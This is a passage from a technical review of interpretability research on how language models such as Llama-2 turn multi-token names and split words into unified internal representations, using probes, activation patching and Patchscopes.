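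| Names | Number | Probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
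| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. The New York results were poor, probably because many of the schools, churches and bridges in that set are obscure.

These readings were fairly stable when the prompt changed. Asking for the place's coordinates made little difference compared with giving the name alone, which suggests that the model retrieves the location even when the prompt doesn't request it. But the readings were noticeably worse when ten random tokens came before the name or when the name was in capitals. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that capitals interfere with detokenization.

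A probe could score well even if the activation contained only a label for the country and not the place's location. It could learn each country's coordinates during training and place every city near the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was left out. For historical figures, leaving out their century raised the error only from 0.129 to 0.133.

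The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence of a map in the model, since labels for larger regions could produce the same result. When they also left whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probes' training data, the error for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.120 to 0.151. The model therefore seems to represent the locations of cities and lakes in a similar format.

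### How much the words alone can explain

Since a probe may rely on the last token alone, its score needs a baseline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, provides several, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. One uses static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and trained the same kind of probe:

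| What the probe received | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B embedding of the last token only | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B embeddings, averaged over the name's tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B activation at the last token, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

The last token alone, before any processing, explains about half of the variation in location. Names contain many geographical clues, and places in the same region tend to appear near similar words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. If how often two places appear together depends mainly on the distance between them, training on the text will arrange the word vectors so that a linear probe can read coordinates from them.

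Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about one identified place or person. On the names that had such a vector, the vectors scored 0.79 for each coordinate and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. Much of the information the probes recover could therefore come from word associations, as long as those associations are with the right entity.

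Most of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Guessing the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, the predictions from every kind of vector were worse than guessing the mean. Gurnee and Tegmark got more favourable results because they left smaller gaps in the training data and used a measure that doesn't require exact coordinates.

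However, Llama-2's activations also contain information about where a place lies within its country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe trained on the remainder still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

This dispute matters more for claims about maps than for claims about how models represent names. To assign a place to the right country, the model usually has to identify which place the name refers to, whereas the article vectors are already matched to specific places. The rise from about 0.55 to 0.88 is therefore good evidence that the last-token activation contains more than the sum of the name's tokens. It is not conclusive for every name, because the model may store more information about one distinctive token than a linear probe can read from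 that token's embedding.

### Different names for the same thing

A representation of a person should also be similar when the text uses a different name for that person. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), using about 160,000 sentences and five models. They measured how well activations from mentions of the same entity clustered together, apart from activations for other entities. Their score combines purity, which falls when a cluster contains other entities, with inverse purity, which falls when an entity's mentions lie outside its cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

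Because a model processing a name can't use the words that come after it, the researchers gave the model each sentence twice and took the activation at the name's last token in the second copy. At the embedding layer of Llama-2-7B, the activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together. By layer 8 they were clearly separate.

Across the models, summary scores were 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names such as "Georgia" and 0.66–0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama-2-7B, the score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 at the embedding layer to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declined. This peak is close to the depth where Feucht and colleagues found token erasure in the same model. This is consistent with the model replacing information about the tokens in a name with information about what the name refers to, although neither study tested whether one change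 causes the other.

The clusters were weaker when the names had little in common. For names as different as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", which the same basketball team has used, the score in Llama-2-7B was about 0.5. The model's answers also varied more. Sakata and colleagues asked it where organisations were founded and headquartered, using different names for each one. The most common answer accounted for 71% of responses when the names were similar but only 39% when they were very different. Each group had just 20 organisations, so the experiment can't rule out that the model had simply learned less about those with very different names.

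The clustering scores also depend on how the researchers compressed the activations. They reduced them to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find directions that separate the groups. Static word vectors compressed in the same way scored much lower, so compression alone doesn't explain the result. But the scores measure grouping only in those 20 dimensions, and mentions of an entity may be less neatly grouped in the full space.

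### When a probe fails

In a strict sense, the "erased" information is almost never gone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for nearly all possible settings of a transformer's weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activation in any model or layer they tested.

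The theorem is weak evidence about what later layers can use, because it counts differences far too small to affect the output. The researchers recovered whole prompts exactly, but their algorithm needed the activations at every position. For names, the result means only that token erasure makes information about the earlier tokens less linearly readable but doesn't delete it. Attention can also still read the earlier tokens' own activations, which is one reason a model can copy a name verbatim.

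A linear probe can miss information even when its format is simple. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for a digit from a maths question in the activation at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe identified it only 12–27% of the time in four models, compared with 10% by chance. Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted their average activation to remove everything they shared. A probe trained on what was left identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and 92–97% in the fourth. More training data helped the ordinary probe, but its accuracy never exceeded 52%, even with 45,000 questions.

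Some of the lost accuracy in Feucht and colleagues' experiment could have the same cause, with a weak signal for "Star" still present but obscured by much larger signals. But Merin's method would be hard to apply to names, because changing "Star Wars" to "Clone Wars" changes the thing named as well as the first token, and a probe could succeed by detecting either change.

There is also evidence that spelling survives in some form. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for information about a word's spelling. At the word's own tokens, the probes predicted its first, last and most frequent letters better than simple clues such as length did. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings. The result doesn't contradict Feucht and colleagues, because each probe used its best layer, which may come before erasure sets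 in. At the word, the probes couldn't predict its length any better than its letters alone could, but they could predict it at the end of a prompt that asked for it. A failed probe at one position therefore doesn't show that the model can't work out the answer at another.

### When a probe succeeds

A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this limit and tried to address it by fixing the activity of a single time-related neuron in Llama-2-7B. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. But they fixed the neuron at every token, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the date a probe reads from the last token of a name.

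In Merin's more specific test of location, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country, which the prompt never names. From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could predict the country from the activation at the prompt's last token with 92–100% accuracy. But replacing that whole activation with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer at any layer up to 20.

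The same replacement at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. Merin then replaced only the directions that distinguish countries, after removing those that the city's token embeddings could explain. The answer still changed in 79% of pairs, while swapping the token directions alone had no effect. So for these cities, the model uses information at the end of the name that does not come from the name's token embeddings. The experiment covers one model and one kind of fact, and because it changes only the country, it can't show whether the activation also identifies the city.

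## Patching experiments on words split into pieces

Researchers can't directly check whether a model has represented "Neil Young" correctly, because nobody knows in advance what that representation should look like. For an ordinary word that the model normally receives as one token, they can use its representation of the intact word as a reference. Llama-2-7B normally receives "cats" as one token, but a researcher can feed it "ca" and "ts" instead and compare the activation at "ts" with what the model computes for the intact word.

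### Recovering a word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues ran this comparison on Wikipedia text. They took single-token words longer than three characters and split each at random into two to five pieces. They then gave Llama-2-7B the 100 tokens that came before the word in the article, followed by the pieces. At every layer, they checked which embedding in the vocabulary was closest to the activation at the last piece.

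From about layer 8, the closest embedding was usually that of the original word. The match rate peaked at more than 80% at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the activation starts to represent the next token instead. Of all the words tested, 93.2% matched in at least one layer. The researchers then introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a character, which usually breaks a word into several tokens. About 40% of the misspelled words still matched the correctly spelled word, again with a peak near layer 15.

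A word that always takes several tokens has no embedding of its own to match, so the researchers copied the activation at its last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word (the next section covers this technique). When the activation came from layers 5–7, which worked best, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, the model never did so with an activation from any layer, so it may not represent those words as units.

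The last token's activation also differs depending on whether the pieces form a real word. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling pieces among 10,000 real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last token's activation at layer 13. Its accuracy was only 61% using the second-to-last token of longer words, so the difference appears mainly once the word is complete.

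Models can cope with much harsher splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks and found that they kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

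In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on rebuilding words from their characters. They gave three models questions split into single characters and removed the direction for each original token from the activations at its characters. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in early layers, but hardly at all when it began in late ones. Blocking attention between characters of the same token had a similar effect, and blocking it in just the first five layers made the original tokens harder to recover.

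Across model families, recovering more of the original tokens doesn't predict a smaller loss of accuracy when words are split. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the original tokens in any layer and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8. Yang and colleagues found that, within a family, models that recover more tokens in early layers are more robust, but they could not explain the differences between families.

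### Canonicity

Checking for the closest embedding gives a yes or no answer. Busigin and Pinter use a graded score called canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between two activations from late in the model:

canonicity = (s · c) / (|s| |c|)

Here s is the activation at the last piece of the split word, and c is the activation at the intact word. A canonicity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers measure it at layer 30, since the final layer reshapes activations to predict the next token. They number layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

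The model's predictions after a split word tend to be closer to those for the intact word when the split has higher canonicity. When "advanced" is split into ad + vanced, Llama-2-7B predicts nearly the same continuations as for the intact word, such as "technology". When it is split into advance + d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

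### Separating attention from the MLP

To find the components that rebuild a word, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that worked with one that failed. The two splits share one piece, so any difference in the outcome must start with the other piece. One pair is po + or, which gives a good representation of "poor" (canonicity 0.91), and err + or, which gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). The patch works as follows:

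1. Run the model on po + or and save the output of layer-1 attention at "or".
2. Run it on err + or, but overwrite the output of layer-1 attention at "or" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the layer-30 activation at "or" with the one for the single token "poor".

Both runs have the same token at the patched position, so the information the patch transfers must come from "po". Across 6,409 pairs of this kind, the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. Before layer 1, patching had no effect because the last position had not yet received any information about the first piece.

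Another 6,254 pairs shared the first piece but not the last, as in fo + lder (0.94) and fo + od (0.51). Patching layer-1 attention closed only 1% of the gap in these pairs, because attention delivers almost the same information about "fo" in both runs. Patching the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization has two stages, in which attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last position and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

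The attention result is stronger than the MLP result. The MLP's output at "lder" may carry information about "lder" itself as well as about "folder", so patching it into fo + od could supply "lder" and leave later layers to combine it with "fo". A control that used MLP outputs from unrelated words closed only 12% of the gap, but those words generally ended in other pieces, so the control doesn't rule this out. Patching from a word such as ho + lder would be a better test.

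The patches also changed the model's predictions. In pairs with different first pieces, failed splits gave the same top prediction as the intact word 3.5% of the time without the attention patch and 27.6% with it. Successful splits did so 60.4% of the time.

Patching three attention heads at the same time closes 39% of the gap, which is most of the attention effect. The vectors these heads write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore seems to deliver a weak signal about the first piece rather than a finished representation of the word.

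Attention also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no single-token form, the researchers measured how closely the patched run matched the run that supplied the activation. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for word sequences and 50.8% for split words. The word sequences didn't need combining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the patch would close for a phrase such as "black hole".

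### Dictionary lookup or gradual construction

Kaplan and colleagues describe MLPs as retrieving words from an inner lexicon, in line with the older proposal that MLPs work like lookup tables. For the words with typos, they applied their closest-embedding test to MLP outputs instead of the whole activation. The correct word appeared in at least one MLP output for 70% of these words, usually a few layers before it dominated the activation.

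The researchers then deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. For words split before a suffix, such as eat + ing, this cut recovery from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. The result is partly circular, because the researchers deleted exactly the vectors that matched the word in their test.

Their test with capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answer. When they split country names in two, Llama-2-7B still gave the correct capital 88% of the time. Deleting random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while deleting the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore relies on the matching outputs, at least for countries whose names also exist as single tokens.

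Busigin and Pinter dispute that this amounts to looking up an entry. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0, which removes the output, to 0.95 at a factor of 1, its normal strength, and declined at higher factors. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

But scaling the output is a weak test of how the MLP produced it. Even if the MLP looked up a stored vector for "poor" and added it to the residual stream, adding half of that vector would move the activation part of the way towards "poor", and canonicity would still change smoothly. To detect a switch inside the MLP, researchers would need to vary its input, for example by gradually strengthening the signal from "po", and check whether the output changes abruptly.

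The two accounts are also more similar than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model can combine several vectors to form a word and store a word in more than one layer. Both accounts fit the finding that canonicity remains at 0.78 without the layer-1 MLP, which shows that other layers produce much of it.

Some newer models contain a literal lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module developed at DeepSeek. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in a large table, and a gate controls how much of the result is added to the residual stream. The gate opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks.

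Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram, a lookup table, with a same-sized model without it. At the last tokens of named entities, activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. This suggests that a model without a table uses several layers to compute what a table can supply at once. The evidence is indirect because the measure compares the overall arrangement of activations, and the table could have changed more than how the model handles names.

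### Longer words and relay positions

When a word has more than two pieces, information from the first piece has further to travel to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces and paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion. They patched the whole activation at the last position, one layer at a time. In Llama-2-7B, this closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third piece therefore adds about three layers, and the next three pieces together add about one.

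These depths are much shallower than the layer-15 peak that Kaplan and colleagues found in the same model. This is because a patch at layer 2 works if the last position already contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, while the closest-embedding test works only when the activation already resembles the intact word's embedding.

The distance between pieces also matters. In three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 instead of layer 5. This suggested that middle positions pass information along. To test this, the researchers corrupted a middle position in a successful split by replacing its activation with the one from the split's failed partner. Both words have the same token there, so the replacement changes only the information that position has gathered from earlier pieces.

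Canonicity at the last position fell, so the middle position had been acting as a relay. Each relay operates over two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately, so the other relays partly compensate when one is corrupted.

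Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models merge the pieces of a split word progressively. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into L + ay + la. They could recover "Lay" from the activation at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the activation at "la" in the fifth. They saw the same pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati. If multi-word names work the same way, the activation at "Limborch" in "Philippus van Limborch" may depend on what earlier positions have already combined.

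### How the depth varies between models

Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers involved varied with the positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, lowers the score in proportion to that distance.

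The table gives the layer by which patching the last position closed 80% of the gap:

| Positional encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference in how many layers are needed. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and uses rotary position encoding, needs one layer for a word split into two pieces. OPT-6.7B is about as large but uses learned position embeddings, and it needs ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to the distance between tokens can find the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first determine which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation, and no two of the twelve models differ only in their position encoding.

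The same difference may help explain why causal tracing peaks much later in GPT-2 XL, which uses learned position embeddings, than in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses rotary encoding. The comparison is only suggestive, because tracing measures how the model recalls facts as well as how it combines the name's tokens.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, show how a model with learned positions can find the right pieces. They examined the weights of the smallest GPT-2 without running it on any text. In the first layer, the score that a head gives to an earlier token j from the current token i is a sum of six terms. One of them depends on the embeddings of the two tokens:

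token term = e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings, W combines the head's weights for comparing tokens, and σ_i and σ_j adjust for the spread of the values at each position. The researchers fixed the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With "iens" as the current token, the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "Jackson", the top two were "Peter" and "Jesse", followed by "Michael".

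A further test checked that these were not isolated cases by measuring how well the term picks out pairs of tokens that are common in ordinary text. Head 7 had an average AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. The weights therefore direct attention to tokens that are both close and likely to belong together.

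"Peter Jackson" is a real name with no single-token form, so this result extends to names, unlike the patching experiments. But it shows only which tokens the first layer is likely to attend to, not what the model builds from the information. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the whole activation after the second layer closed just 2.3% of the gap, so these models mostly combine the pieces in later layers.

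### Predicting which splits will fail

If early layers do most of the combining of a word's pieces, their activations should show whether the combining has succeeded. In Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged each group's layer-2 activations at the last piece, and subtracted one average from the other. They scored each new word by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction.

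This probe separated successful splits from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 when tested on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, since their outcomes are the least clear. A developer who wanted to flag badly split words in real text would have to handle those splits too.

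### Adding whole words to the vocabulary

Vocabulary expansion is a practical test of whether one vector can replace several tokens. Developers add new tokens to an existing model so that the same text takes fewer tokens, and each new token needs an embedding. A common shortcut is to average the embeddings of the pieces. If the activation at the last piece represents the whole word, it should be a better initial embedding than that average.

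Kaplan and colleagues tried this in Llama-2-7B. They took the activation from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word, converted it to the format of an embedding with a linear map, and adjusted the new embeddings in a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. They did the same with averaged embeddings for comparison. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct where the next word was one of the added ones, counting either the new token or the word's original first piece:

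| Text | Original model | Averaged pieces | Last-token activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |

The activation contains information that the average of the pieces lacks. The expanded models also processed 10.5–14.5% fewer tokens, with almost no loss of accuracy across all words.

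Mehta and colleagues tested the approach in 14 languages, mainly with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Languages in non-Latin scripts have the most to gain, since Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for English. For several of these languages, embeddings built from activations scored about 20 points higher on benchmarks than the alternatives. They also developed FragMend, which adds tokens for recoverable parts of words, such as "Lay", as well as for whole words. It found two to three times as many new tokens in the same text and reduced the text's token count in every language.

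In languages with a Latin alphabet, the approach did worse than averaging the pieces, which worked best. It also did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic. This is probably because a good vector depends on the model having learned the word, and the model's activations for words in these languages are weaker to begin with.

Researchers can also train the single vector directly. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, replaced the pieces of words such as "palatable" (pal + at + able) with one new embedding and adjusted it until the activations at later positions matched those from the original pieces. On biomedical benchmarks, eight models scored an average of 66.5% with the original tokens, 60.8% when each new embedding was the mean of its pieces' embeddings, and 64.6% with the trained embeddings.

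However, a model's ability to use one vector for several tokens doesn't prove that it forms such a vector itself. In *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to merge two to four tokens into one input vector for an unchanged model. They chose more than 2 million sequences by frequency alone, so the list includes units like "New York" but may also include sequences that aren't units. With about 38% fewer tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the same top prediction at 79.2% of positions. Because merging works for sequences chosen this way, its success is weaker evidence about the model's own units than the comparison with averaged pieces.

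### Names with no single-token form

Canonicity requires an intact token to compare against, so Busigin and Pinter had to leave out every word that the tokenizer always splits. As they acknowledge, this excludes the rare words, technical terms and proper names for which detokenization probably matters most. Their two-stage mechanism is well supported for common English words split by hand, but nobody has shown that it builds representations of names like "Neil Young" or "Space Needle".

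Models may process names differently from words split into pieces. A model almost never sees "po" followed by "or" in training, because the tokenizer normally keeps "poor" as one token. It sees "Neil" followed by "Young" in the same form every time, and could have learned a dedicated way to process the pair. The model can also converge on its existing representation of a split word, which it can't do for a name. Finally, the pieces of a name are often meaningful words, which the model may need to keep available in case the text turns out to be about someone else called Neil.

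SuperBPE, the tokenizer that merges frequent phrases into single tokens, offers a partial solution. In a model trained with it, a researcher could split one of these phrases back into separate words and measure canonicity as before. This would test common phrases and famous names, but not the rarer names that no tokenizer stores as a single token.

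## Moving a name's activation into another prompt

A name like "Neil Young" has no single-token version to compare against, but a researcher can copy the activation at "Young" into an unrelated prompt and see what the model writes. The new prompt doesn't contain the name, so if the model writes it or describes the singer, the copied activation must have contained enough information to identify him.

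### How Patchscopes works

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned this idea into a general method. Most activation patching measures whether a known answer becomes more or less likely. A Patchscope instead places the activation in a prompt that leads the model to put its content into words, as in the repetition test that Kaplan and colleagues used for whole words. It has four steps:

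1. Run a source prompt that contains the name, and save the activation at one layer and position, usually the name's last token.
2. Convert the activation if it is going into a different model. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
3. Run a target prompt up to a chosen layer. This prompt has a placeholder token, such as "x", where a name would normally go.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's activation at that layer with the saved one, and let the model generate text.

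The target prompt determines what information about the activation appears in the model's output. For example, "The capital of x is" tests whether the model can produce a country's capital from the activation. To get descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote three examples of a subject followed by a short description, then added the placeholder. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the placeholder's new activation represents.

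A Patchscope needs no training, and it often recovers more than a linear probe does. In GPT-J, it did significantly better than probes on six of twelve kinds of fact and significantly worse on one. It found a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the scoring favored the Patchscope, which got one attempt for every layer where the activation could be inserted and succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens of any attempt. The probe got a single guess, and for half of the tasks the researchers had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing it.

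### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the activation at "Wales" from each early layer and inserted it at the same layer of the description prompt:

| Layer | What the model described | Part of the name this reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
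| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns and queens consort | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates | The whole name |

In the earliest layers, the activation for "Diana, Princess of Wales" produces only a description of Wales, which matches the name's last token. The description reflects "Princess" by layer 4 and "Diana" by layer 6, so the last token seems to gather information from nearby tokens before more distant ones. For "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

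The layer-6 description gives the years 1961–1997, but the activation may not have contained them. Once the activation has identified Diana, the layers above the patch can retrieve her dates from the model's weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. As with causal tracing, the description also doesn't show that the name's pieces had already merged, since the layers above the patch could combine them.

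To check the pattern on more names, the researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They scored each description by its word overlap with the one on Wikipedia. The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and they were much lower for the least popular subjects. The fall may come from the method itself, because patching into a later layer leaves the placeholder's own activations in the layers below, and later positions can still read "x" from them.

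Another experiment tested whether the model can use such an activation to answer a question. Vicuna 13B often fails on questions like "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", even when it can name both the company and its chief executive. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 50%, which suggests that one activation can stand for a company that the text only describes. The set had only 46 questions, and an answer counted as correct if the method worked with any combination of layers.

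Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They insert an activation in place of a message and ask Llama-2-70B-Chat to summarise the message. The model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the activation supplied. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". They therefore score each word of the output:

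relevancy = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no activation inserted)

A word scores near zero if the earlier words already make it likely. A high score is good evidence that the word depends on the activation, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the activation could still contain the information that word conveys. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of a text-based game, where the model chose the correct one of two possible states of an object 60–80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

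### Writing out the exact name

Descriptions are hard to score because a vague one can be partly right. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, instead required the model to write the exact name. They gave it only two input vectors: the activation from the name's last token, and a task vector that takes the place of a written instruction. They trained the task vector to make the model write the right names as often as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed.

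Each layer has one task vector for all names. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this vector has 2,560 numbers, far too few to store the thousands of names in the training data, so the information that distinguishes one name from another must come from the activation.

The researchers tested nine models from the Pythia and Phi families, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on names from news articles. About 87% of the names took two or more tokens, and the median was three. As a control, they trained new task vectors to recover random three-token sequences from the same articles. These are Phi-2's exact-match rates at its best layers:

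| What the model received | Names | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token activation | 64% | 9% |
| Last-token activation and the original text | 93% | 19% |

The control tests whether attention just copies the preceding tokens to the last position, which the Diana example leaves open. If it did, the model should be able to recover random sequences about as well as names, but it rarely recovers the random ones. This fits the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama models. For names, though, the model can often reproduce the tokens from whatever replaced them.

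But part of the gap exists simply because the tokens of a name are easier to guess from one another than those of a random sequence. Phi-2 recovered 33% of the names (including single-token names) from the last token's embedding alone, before any layer had processed it. The layers therefore add about 31 percentage points. A control with common phrases that aren't names would show how much of this gain is specific to names.

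Morand and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, which gave 51%. The average contains every token but loses their order, and in one case the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last token's middle-layer activation did better, so it contains more than the unordered tokens.

Averaging the middle-layer activations across a name's tokens further raised the score for reproducing the name's wording. But the averaged vector was less useful for predicting facts about what the name refers to, such as the country where a landmark stands.

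### Common names and rare ones

Recovering a name depended more on how often it appears in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, than on how many tokens it has. For frequent names, the last token's activation in the middle layers was usually enough to recover the whole name, almost as if the name were a single vocabulary item. Larger models recovered more names.

Rare names often failed, and Phi-2's mistakes show what their activations still contained:

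| Original name | What Phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |
| Wenchang | Changsha |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin |
| Rangoon | Yangon |

Bjorndalen and Dæhlie are both Norwegian skiers, and Wenchang and Changsha are both Chinese cities. The activations seem to have preserved the kind of person or place and some of the spelling, but not enough to identify the right one. "Yangon" is the current name of Rangoon, so the model identified the city, but the scoring counts the answer as a failure. The 64% figure therefore understates how often the activation identifies what the name refers to.

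When the original text is available, the model can use attention to copy the name's earlier tokens. It still has to work out where the name begins, and the low score for random sequences suggests that it isn't simply copying the last three tokens. For a rare name, the model apparently leaves some of the wording at the earlier positions and retrieves it when it writes the name again.

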